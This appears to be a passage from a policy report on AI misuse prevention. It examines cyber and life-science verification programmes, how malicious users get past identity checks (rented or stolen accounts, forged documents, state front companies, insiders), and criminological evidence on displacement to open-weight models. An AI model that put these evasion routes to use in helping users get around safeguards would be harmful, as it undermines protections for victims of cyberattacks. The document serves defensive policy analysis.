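The company's Cyber Verification Program was a more open route for security professionals who wanted fewer blocks on other Claude models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The tiers work as follows, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

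| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

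Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for evidence of security work. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted report.

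Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. By default, Anthropic retains approved users' data, and people review the warnings from its automated systems. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

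Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for those, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. Without that approval, a user who asks Claude Opus 5.5 a dual-use question about virology or toxicology gets an answer from the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is refining its safeguards partly by considering "trust signals" from each account. This could save some honest users from having to apply, but people can't easily correct a judgement about them if they don't know what it is based on.

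### How malicious users get through

The simplest way past an identity check is to use the account of somebody who has already passed it. Mitchell (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, that members of OpenAI's trusted access programme had to log in with a physical security key. The key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who has only the password can't get in.

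Businesses often connect their software to a model with an access key, which is easier to steal. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace these keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the attacker who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have had to steal at least two replacements. Anthropic already refuses access keys in the programme's two higher tiers, and will stop accepting them in the Defense tier from 15 December 2026.

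None of this stops an owner who rents out an account, because the owner can hand over the security key or type in the customer's requests. Resellers already sell ordinary AI accounts in large numbers. Limits on the number of users help a little, as does Anthropic's rule that a security firm needs separate approval to work for clients. Under that approval, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished report.

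Forged documents are another risk. A live selfie is harder to fake than a photograph of a passport. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks should stop most petty criminals, but a state can issue real passports under false names and set up a real company. The Russian operatives who opened a research centre in Latin America and hired local staff could presumably have opened a small security firm, waited a year and hired two certified testers.

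Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users after correcting "a technical issue in our verification process", and asked them to reapply. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused one.

Insiders are the hardest to stop because their credentials are real. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Someone in his position would have passed a check of identity, employer and scientific purpose.

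Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five recent cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, but the cases show why a provider can't treat a scientific career as proof that a request is safe. For Red Team and Specialized access, Anthropic requires organisations to attest that they carry out background checks. These checks can reveal a criminal record but not a plan to cause harm, so monitoring after approval is more useful against insiders than a stricter application form.

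### Honest users who are left out

In the invented example, 4,900 honest people stay under the ordinary restrictions. Some of them will have tried to verify and failed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being told the account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher immediately, and a teammate had got into OpenAI's after several attempts on different devices. A staff member replied that OpenAI could not override or explain the result, and that there were no retries or appeals.

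This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a software fault. OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days. Explaining a rejection would help honest applicants correct mistakes, but it would also show dishonest ones what to fake. A reasonable compromise would be for a second person to review the evidence whenever an applicant appeals, without revealing every detail of the check.

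Others are honest but can't meet the conditions. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert an organisation's access or a government could compel the organisation to hand it over. This is sensible, but it counts against a hospital's security team in an authoritarian country for something they can't control. A power company outside the United States that wants Specialized access must accept a review involving a foreign government, although Anthropic says most such companies need only the Defense tier.

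Access also depends on money and connections. Individuals need a paid plan, and those applying to OpenAI also need a security key. A bank with a certified security programme can easily assemble the evidence for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but this is harder for a self-taught tester in Nairobi whose clients don't give written references. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which may favour people who are already well known. Biologists can't enter OpenAI's life science programme if their university has no contract with the company.

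These exclusions affect safety as well as fairness. Criminals attack small hospitals and poor countries' ministries, and defenders there will find fewer of the flaws in their own systems if they have weaker tools. Forrester argued in June that Mythos had widened the divide between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity, partly because of its price.

A provider can help some of these people without verifying them. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects for flaws with its strongest models. The maintainers get the results without needing unrestricted access to the models. A criminal gains much less from a service like this than from an approved account, especially if the provider checks that the person asking maintains the project.

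### The privacy cost

Verified users give up privacy both when they apply and whenever they use the model. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters.

A leak of passports and selfies is dangerous because people can't change their faces. Some security researchers also work under pseudonyms, since companies have sometimes threatened to sue people who reported flaws. A provider can reduce the risk by using an outside company that checks the document and reports only whether it is valid. But that company then has the passport, and may also have documents from customers of many other services.

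Stored conversations can be even more sensitive. A penetration tester's chat history may list every unfixed weakness in a client's network, and anyone who broke into the provider's records could use the list to attack that network. The tester's contract may also forbid sharing such details.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode existing contracts in which it had promised to store no data, although the company said it would not train models on the data and would delete it on time in almost all cases. Anthropic's original application form for the Cyber Verification Program, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data the company did not retain.

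Anthropic has since softened both positions. Organisations exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can now use the verification programme internally without stored data. Others will be able to keep the records in their own cloud storage once that system is generally available. OpenAI treats trusted access and zero retention as separate permissions. An organisation can have both, but it must set up a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary retention.

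Some retention is hard to avoid, because once a provider has loosened its classifiers for a user, monitoring is one of the few ways it can notice that the user is an impostor or has turned malicious. Thirty days seems defensible for users with access to the most dangerous capabilities, because an attack can take weeks. That period is harder to justify for someone who only wants help with malware analysis, and a shorter one might work nearly as well for the lowest tier. Providers could test this by checking how old the relevant conversations were in past investigations.

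### A wide programme or a small circle

OpenAI argues for wide access because attackers will soon use AI on a large scale, including models from other companies and open-weight models, and defenders everywhere need good tools before then. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A few large companies can't fix everyone's software, and the people who know an obscure hospital system best may work for a firm that no AI company has heard of.

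Wide-access programmes need published rules, because nobody can judge tens of thousands of applicants by reputation. The rules let people check in advance whether they qualify, and make it harder for a provider to favour its biggest customers. But malicious applicants can also use them to learn which documents to obtain.

OpenAI also extends access through other businesses. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security companies can build OpenAI's models into the products and services they sell. Axios lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among them. This could protect many organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI depends on its partners to notice when a customer misuses the models.

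The argument for limiting access to a small group is that each new member could be an attacker. If one approved person in 9,000 is malicious, a group of 150 has about a 2% chance of including at least one, while a group of 45,000 has a chance of over 99%. A provider can also vet 150 applicants far more thoroughly than 45,000, and give them time to fix the most important software before attackers have an equally good model.

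However, 150 organisations contain many more than 150 people. If each has 25 approved users, 3,750 people have access, and the chance that at least one is malicious rises to about 34%. The number of people with access is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of organisations.

Glasswing's results so far also suggest that giving access to a small group isn't enough. In October, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This supports wider access if the main problem is that too few people can find flaws. If the problem is that too few people can fix them, wider access will help mainly where the new users maintain the software themselves.

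Both companies have moved towards wide access to defensive help and narrow access to the strongest offensive tools. That seems right to me, because a provider can much more easily tolerate five impostors who can analyse malware than five who can attack a power grid. But this approach works only if the wide tier is useful, and Daybreak Blue was barely useful on the most advanced requests.

### The missing figures

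Neither company has published approval rates for these programmes, the number of verified users it has caught misusing their access, or how long applicants actually wait. The only published figures for waiting times are targets. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, but doesn't say how much longer.

Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how closely the real programmes resemble the invented example. Approval rates by country and type of applicant would show which groups are being left out. A provider could estimate how many rejected applicants were honest by having experienced reviewers look again at a random sample of rejected applications.

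Abuse will be harder to measure because it should be rare. To rule out a rate above 1 in 9,000 with 95% confidence, a provider would need about 27,000 verified users with no detected abuse, and it would still have to assume that its monitoring caught every case. A quicker test would be for the provider to pay investigators to apply with false identities and front companies, then publish how many it approved.

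## Where blocked users go

People who fail an identity check, lose an account or are blocked by a classifier can still switch to another tool. Criminologists call this displacement and have been trying to measure it since the 1970s.

### Kinds of displacement

Displacement takes six main forms, each with a likely counterpart in AI misuse:

| What changes | Ordinary crime | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
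| Place | A drug dealer moves to the next street | A banned user moves to another company's model |
| Time | A burglar waits until the guard goes home | A hacker waits for a less restricted model that can do the job |
| Target | A thief picks a car without an alarm | A fraudster looks for victims who fall for cruder messages |
| Method | A burglar who can't pick the lock breaks a window | A propagandist goes back to writing articles by hand |
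| Offence | A bank robber takes up drug dealing | A would-be hacker takes up romance scams |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A new gang serves a banned gang's customers |

In the last row, the original offender may really have stopped. Replacement is most likely where customers keep paying, because removing one seller leaves an opening for another. It seems very unlikely for a lone poisoner, who has no customers for someone else to take over.

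Some displacement is still an improvement. If a robber takes up shoplifting, the number of crimes may stay the same, but fewer people get hurt.

A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it covers, an effect that Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd named "diffusion of benefits" in 1994. Burglars who hear that some houses on a street have alarms may avoid the whole street because they can't tell which houses have them. Similarly, a fraudster who loses an account with one AI company might assume that the others are watching too.

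### The displacement quotient

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure of how much of a gain displacement cancels, the weighted displacement quotient. It needs crime counts from before and after the measure in three areas: the target area, a buffer zone around it where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area that is too far away to be affected. Here is an invented example with burglaries:

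| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 100 | 54 |
| Buffer (B) | 200 | 189 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 |

Burglary fell in the buffer zone, which looks like diffusion of benefits. But it fell by 10% in the control area, where the police did nothing new, so the buffer zone should have dropped from 200 to 180. The quotient corrects for this by dividing each count by the control area's count for the same period:

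quotient = (B after / C after − B before / C before) / (A after / C after − A before / C before)

This gives (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.06 − 0.10), or −0.25. The target area had 36 fewer burglaries than the control trend predicted, and the buffer zone had nine more. Displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain, and the two areas together had 27 fewer burglaries than predicted.

If the measure reduced crime in the target area, a positive quotient means the benefits spread beyond it. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means displacement exceeded the gain. If the measure barely worked, the denominator is close to zero, so the quotient can be enormous even when the spillover is small.

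Researchers also have to guess where displaced crime would go. For burglary, the surrounding streets are a sensible guess. Misuse displaced from an AI service could move to any other model, including those run on private computers, and nobody counts the misuse there.

### Evidence from physical crime

Guerette and Bowers published the best-known review of displacement in 2009. Of more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. These contained 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

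The 26% is a share of the results, not of the prevented crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the percentages are only a general guide. Evaluators could also miss crime that had moved somewhere they did not look. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement with the original reduction in crime. The Center notes that where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction.

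*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises a project in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed mainly to study crime displacement. Most earlier evaluators had looked for displacement only as an afterthought. The project's full results had appeared in *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006).

Police concentrated on two small areas, one with a lot of street prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence. The researchers marked out two zones of nearby streets around each area and told officers to give those zones no extra attention. Trained observers then made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each and counted what they saw.

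In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%. It also fell in the two surrounding zones, by 63% and 55% after adjusting for citywide trends. Drug activity fell by 55% in the other target area and also seemed to fall nearby, but there was too little of it there to rule out chance.

Interviews with people arrested in the target areas helped explain why so few had moved. Only three prostitutes and six drug offenders, about one in ten of each group, said they had taken their business elsewhere. Offenders knew their own streets, and other dealers already controlled the other areas. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said.

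Prostitutes more often changed how they worked. Some began arranging meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. A few worked very late at night, and one tried selling drugs but used them herself.

Offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended, so some may have avoided the nearby streets too. Others were in jail and could not offend anywhere. Both explanations fit the fall in crime outside the target areas.

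The study had only two sites and no comparison sites, although the citywide adjustment partly makes up for that. The researchers planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because the police carried out the measures inconsistently. Burglars may be more willing to travel than dealers with regular customers.

The Jersey City study is good evidence that offenders do not automatically move when blocked. But the dealers there stayed put partly because rival gangs might have killed them if they moved. An AI user can open another company's website in a minute without that danger, so displacement is probably more common in AI misuse than the low figures from street crime suggest.

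### What happens when there is a substitute

Until the 1960s, British homes cooked and heated with poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter in a textbook on crime prevention, recounts how Clarke and Pat Mayhew traced the effect on suicide. Suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas accounted for more than 40% of them in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

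Total suicides would have fallen by a little over 40% if nobody had switched to another method and nothing else had changed, and would have stayed the same if everybody had switched. The actual fall was much closer to 40%, so most people apparently did not switch, even though other methods were available. Other causes may have contributed, but suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time.

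Clarke and Mayhew argued that crime should be even easier to prevent in this way, because its motives are usually less deep. That is plausible for impulsive crimes, as with the smaller paracetamol packs. It is less convincing for people who commit crimes for a living, since they have a strong reason to find a new method and plenty of time to do it.

Car theft in London gives a less encouraging result. From January 1971, all new cars in England had steering locks, but older cars did not need them. Mayhew and others compared the cars taken in 1969 and 1973:

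| | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars taken | 192 | 47 |
| Older cars taken | 725 | 871 |
| All cars taken | 917 | 918 |

Thefts of new cars fell by 145 and thefts of older cars rose by 146. If thefts would otherwise have stayed level, the displacement quotient is about −1, and thieves switched to older cars. But the data cover only two years and include no control area, so part of the rise could reflect a general increase in car theft.

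West Germany required locks on old and new cars alike in the early 1960s, and car theft there fell substantially. The locks probably had less effect in London because unprotected cars were still just as easy to find and nearly as good to drive. AI safeguards at one company could have the same weakness if a comparable model elsewhere lacks them.

The effect of cutting off supply can also fade. In 1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine nationwide. A 2009 study by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, but these effects didn't last.

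But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions came close to theirs within 18 months. Makers of the drug had evidently found other supplies. Supply was about as concentrated as anyone designing a targeted measure could hope for, yet the effect of removing the two largest suppliers lasted little more than a year. It still helped the people who stayed out of hospital, but a study that stopped after six months would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

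### Services that sell attacks

Police takedowns of illegal online services, such as those that sell denial-of-service attacks, resemble AI bans more closely. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers with little technical skill can buy them for a few dollars a month, and often use them against rivals in online games.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two rounds of takedowns by the FBI and its partners:

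| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

The first round removed about half of the services then operating, including many of the largest. Those that returned used new web addresses, usually very similar to the old ones, but got 80 to 90% fewer visits than before. So most customers did not follow them to their new addresses.

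The number of attacks then recovered. The two biggest services, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived both rounds of seizures, and new small services opened. New offenders seem to have replaced the old ones, although some customers may have found other ways to attack. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many visitors already knew of other services.

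The fall in attacks may be partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

They suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed sellers. The second round supports this, because nine of its 11 targets had already come back once. If a provider repeatedly bans the same persistent group, each round will likewise probably achieve less than the last, because the people who give up easily will already have left.

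Warnings sometimes worked better than seizures. In an earlier campaign, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people looking for these services that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Many customers were teenagers who wrongly believed the attacks were legal, so they probably learned something new from the warning.

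### The attempt to remove a forum

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, particularly against transgender and disabled people. In September 2022, after public pressure, several technology companies stopped providing the services that kept it online. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the forum and its members over the following months.

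The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Many of its members moved at once to the messaging app Telegram, where activity at times exceeded the forum's earlier level. They returned when the forum came back online. Members did not shift significantly to the forum's main rival, perhaps because they wanted to stay with people they knew.

By the end of the year, activity on the forum had fallen by about half. The most active 9% of members had written about 80% of the posts. About half of these core members posted again after the disruption, compared with 13% of everyone else. Core members who stayed wrote about three posts a day, only slightly fewer than before.

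These percentages exaggerate how many people the disruption drove away. The study counted everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have lost interest years earlier. Active members tend to stay longer in any community, so some of the gap between the core and the rest would probably have appeared in an ordinary year. Even so, the fall in total activity was too sudden for normal turnover to explain.

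Publicity also brought nearly 1,500 newcomers to the forum, and for the first few weeks their posts were more abusive than those of existing members. Vu and colleagues add that the forum's activity returned to its earlier level at one point after the main study period. They could not measure harassment outside the forum, so nobody knows whether fewer posts meant fewer victims.

The forum's operator remained free, had copies of all its content and worked hard to restore it. An AI company has an advantage here because a banned user can't keep a copy of its most capable closed model, and must regain access or settle for something else.

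### The choices of a blocked AI user

A blocked user can open a new account, switch to another company's model, use an older model or run an open-weight model. A new account gives access to the same model, so it can undo a ban completely. It helps much less against a classifier, which checks requests from new and old accounts alike.

A blocked user may benefit from moving to a company with looser safeguards. How well society is protected therefore depends heavily on the most permissive provider of a comparably capable model. If the leading companies all block a type of request, a determined user has to accept a weaker tool, just as a German car thief had to deal with the lock. If only one company blocks it, the restriction may burden that company's legitimate customers while misusers go elsewhere.

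A company may guard an older model less strictly because it is usually less capable. Fallback automatically switches the user to such a model. The provider is choosing to displace the user, with the advantage that it can still see them.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a developer that has published one can neither monitor its users nor ban them.

Some actors already use several models. OpenAI's October 2025 report described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, seemingly for other companies' models. When outside testers tried to build attacks with Claude Fable 5.1, they succeeded only when a less capable model supplied the critical steps. After ChatGPT refused to help the group targeting Japan's prime minister, the group apparently went ahead without it.

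These cases show that some blocked users switch to other models, but not how often this happens. Investigators notice a switch mainly when an actor mentions another model or leaves traces of one. They learn nothing about people who give up after a refusal or who switch without saying so.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much a user loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how capable that model is. Researchers usually express its capability as a lag, the number of months between its release and that of the earlier closed model that performs about as well.

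In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and several "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's results for DeepSeek, and *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

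| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, on average | General | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

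Most estimates therefore fall between four and eight months. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so its newer figure is an improvement for open-weight models. But in October 2025 Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months, slightly less than its estimate for 2026. The organisations use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result.

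A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its parameters, was still well below the best closed models.

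A model weaker than the best ones may still be good enough for a particular crime. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

The price and safeguards of open-weight models don't hold users back much either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

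Most of this evidence concerns hacking. A six-month lag in hacking does not imply the same lag in designing a virus, where a model may depend on specialised data and the user also needs a laboratory.

### How much harm a block averts

The net benefit of a block depends on how many people move and how useful their new tool is:

share of harm averted = 1 − (share who move × usefulness of the substitute)

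Suppose a provider blocks 100 users who would each have caused the same amount of harm. Sixty give up, and 40 move to a tool that is half as useful and do half as much harm with it. The remaining harm is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of the original, so the block averts 80%. Counting every blocked user as a success would put that figure at 100%, and assuming that they all move to an equally good tool would put it at 0%.

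Open-weight models may be about half as useful as the leading models for some hacking tasks. The Decoder described a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human would need. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months, and open-weight models were about that far behind, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

A model that can handle tasks only half as long may enable more or less than half the harm, depending on the attack. It may be useless if the attack has to succeed in one long run and the model can manage only half of it, but nearly as useful as a stronger model if a person can split the work and take over when the model gets stuck.

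The estimate gets worse as substitutes improve, for two reasons. Each person who moves can do more harm, and more people find it worthwhile to move. The next table shows the share of harm averted in each case:

| Usefulness of the substitute | If 40 of 100 move | If 70 of 100 move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 75% | 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 64% | 37% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

If the substitute improves from 50% to 90% and nobody else switches to it, the benefit falls from 80% to 64%. If the better tool also attracts 30 more people, the benefit falls to 37%. A provider that measured a safeguard's benefit only once could go on burdening honest users just as much for less than half of the original benefit.

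For any one capability, then, a block mostly delays misuse. If open-weight models catch up in about six months, anyone can then get the same help without the provider's safeguards. AISI describes this delay as a window in which defenders who have the best closed models can prepare. The block only postpones an attack unless defenders find and fix the flaw it relies on before open-weight models can exploit it.

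The same reasoning suggests that providers should regularly drop old restrictions. Once open-weight models are better than the fallback model at some task, a criminal has no reason to accept the fallback, but a bank's security team whose employer forbids open-weight models may have no alternative. This doesn't make safeguards on new models pointless after six months, because by then there is usually a stronger closed model to protect.

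### Why skilled actors move more easily

The calculation so far assumes that everyone does the same amount of harm, but the people who move elsewhere are probably more dangerous than those who give up.

A skilled hacker who is blocked can tell which other model is good enough, run it on rented hardware, and notice when its answers are wrong, while someone who has never written a program needs a tool that works without these skills. Skilled actors also lose less when they switch, because they can do more of the work themselves. An organised gang can justify spending a week rebuilding its tools around a new model because it will use them on thousands of victims, but that effort makes no sense for someone who wants to play one nasty trick on a neighbour.

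Suppose that, of 100 blocked users, the 60 who give up would each have caused one unit of harm and the 40 who move to a substitute would each have caused ten, for a total of 460 units. If the substitute is half as useful, the movers still cause 200 units, so the block averts 57% of the harm, compared with 80% if all users were equally harmful. If the substitute is 90% as useful, the movers cause 360 units and the block averts only 22%.

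Displacement can therefore be worse when a few committed users do most of the harm, because the harm falls little even if most other users quit. On Kiwi Farms, the most active users wrote most of the posts and were also more likely to return.

Dangerous users aren't always skilled, however, so a block can still stop a would-be mass killer who knows little about AI. The gap between skilled and unskilled users may also shrink, because skilled people can package an open-weight model for others, who then need to know only where to find it. Denial-of-service sellers did the same for attacks that once took some expertise, and websites that share ready-made deepfake models do it for abusive images.

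### Losing sight of a user

A provider that drives away a user also loses its chance to learn what that person is planning. Suppose that monitoring a group of users, followed by bans and referrals, would prevent 30% of the harm they cause and leave 70%. If blocking them instead caused 40% of them to move to a tool half as useful, 20% of the harm would remain. But if 80% moved to a tool that is 90% as useful, 72% would remain, slightly more than with monitoring.

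Because blocked users can move to other services, a provider may have reason to quietly watch some low-level misuse instead of blocking it at once, particularly when good substitutes exist and investigators need time to identify the rest of a gang. It would be reckless to do this with requests where one answer could help someone kill thousands of people. The provider would also have to justify its decision to anyone robbed while it watched. Fallback avoids part of this dilemma because it withholds the most useful help but gives the user less reason to leave than a block would.

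### Measuring displacement between models

AI companies publish counts of bans and refusals, but not estimates of how many blocked users give up. They can check how many banned actors return under new accounts, and how many users keep trying, turn to harmless work or stop using the service after a request is blocked. But someone who stops may have given up or moved to another model, so these figures alone can't show how many gave up.

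Companies could learn more about where blocked users go by comparing records. If one company tightened its rules on fake invoices, the others could check whether requests for them rose on their own services in the following weeks. Those other services would be the buffer zone, and a kind of misuse that the new rules did not cover could serve as the control. To protect users' privacy, the companies could share only weekly totals. The comparison would still miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model.

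Sudden restrictions offer a natural test of where blocked users go. When X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, researchers could have counted sexualised images of real people on other sites before and after. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, which removed a leading model for almost three weeks, is a limited test because Anthropic's other models stayed available and few criminals can have come to depend on a model that was three days old.

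The most useful data would be victims' reports to banks and the police. These include fraud committed with any model or with none, so they would show whether a safeguard had reduced fraud overall. But the effect of one company's change may be too small to detect among all the other causes of fraud. Companies could make it easier to detect by introducing a new restriction in some countries a few months before others and giving independent researchers the dates.

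## How the best mix depends on the kind of harm

To prevent heart attacks, a health service can find and treat the people most at risk, or it can try to lower everyone's risk slightly, for instance by persuading bakers to use less salt. In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy. They correspond roughly to targeted and universal measures against AI misuse, but deliberate harm differs from disease in ways that affect when each strategy works.

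### High-risk people and whole populations

The high-risk strategy offers treatment to people who have a clear reason to want it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that it tends to attract money and political attention for that reason. But Rose pointed out that it can miss most cases. In the figures he used, mothers aged 45 or over were about 50 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had half of the affected ones. Mothers aged 40 or over had only 13% of the affected babies.

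A measure that reaches everyone can therefore prevent more cases. Rose's "prevention paradox" is that such a measure may greatly benefit the population while doing almost nothing for each person who takes part. For example, most people who fasten a seat belt would have arrived safely without it. Other researchers use the same name for the underlying arithmetic, in which many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk.

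*Can Rose's paradox be useful in delinquency prevention?* (Christoffersen and Joshi, 2015) tested this arithmetic on about 54,000 Danes born in 1984. The study used more than 20 facts about each person, such as violence in the family and school results, to predict who would get a police record between the ages of 15 and 22. About 11% did. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk included only 27% of those who got a record. The 20% with the highest predicted risk included 72%, but most people in that larger group got no record during those years.

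This is compatible with the Swedish finding by Falk and colleagues that 1% of people had 63% of violent convictions. The Swedish figure covers every conviction, and the worst offenders were identified afterwards, while the Danish figures cover first records and come from attempts to identify people beforehand. A few people may commit most of the violence even though most first offenders come from outside any small group that anyone could have identified in advance.

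The result also depends on what counts as a case. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* describes a warning by Delfabbro and King that the paradox means little unless researchers count only harms serious enough to affect people's lives. A provider will probably find that casual users cause most misuse if it counts every crude joke, but it may well find the opposite if it counts only emptied bank accounts.

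Rose's reasoning only partly applies to AI misuse. Nearly everyone has some chance of a heart attack, so lowering everyone's risk prevents some heart attacks. But nearly all AI users have no wish to hurt anybody, so giving them worse answers prevents no harm. Refusing a virologist's questions, for example, wastes their time without making them any less likely to poison someone. Unlike heart disease, people who misuse AI also adapt to countermeasures, as when a scammer who loses an account opens another.

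The usual argument for universal measures against misuse therefore differs from Rose's. Providers restrict all users because they can't tell which few are dangerous, whereas Rose wanted to reach the majority because they produced most of the cases.

Rose's argument does apply to opportunists. In the sample of Grok's images from early 2026, people with a single confirmed case were responsible for 44% of the sexualised images of real people. A measure that applies to everyone can also change the behaviour of the worst offenders. *The puzzles and paradoxes of youth crime prevention* (Homel, 2005) reports that accidents fell a lot after Australian police began giving drivers random breath tests. Catching and convicting drunk drivers had done little to deter others. After the random tests began, most high-risk drivers became much safer and low-risk drivers became slightly safer. The effect may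 be weaker for AI, because a blocked user can often switch to another model, while drivers had no other roads to use.

### A simple model of harm

A short formula helps to compare measures across different kinds of misuse:

total harm = sum over all actors of (attempts × chance of success × damage per success)

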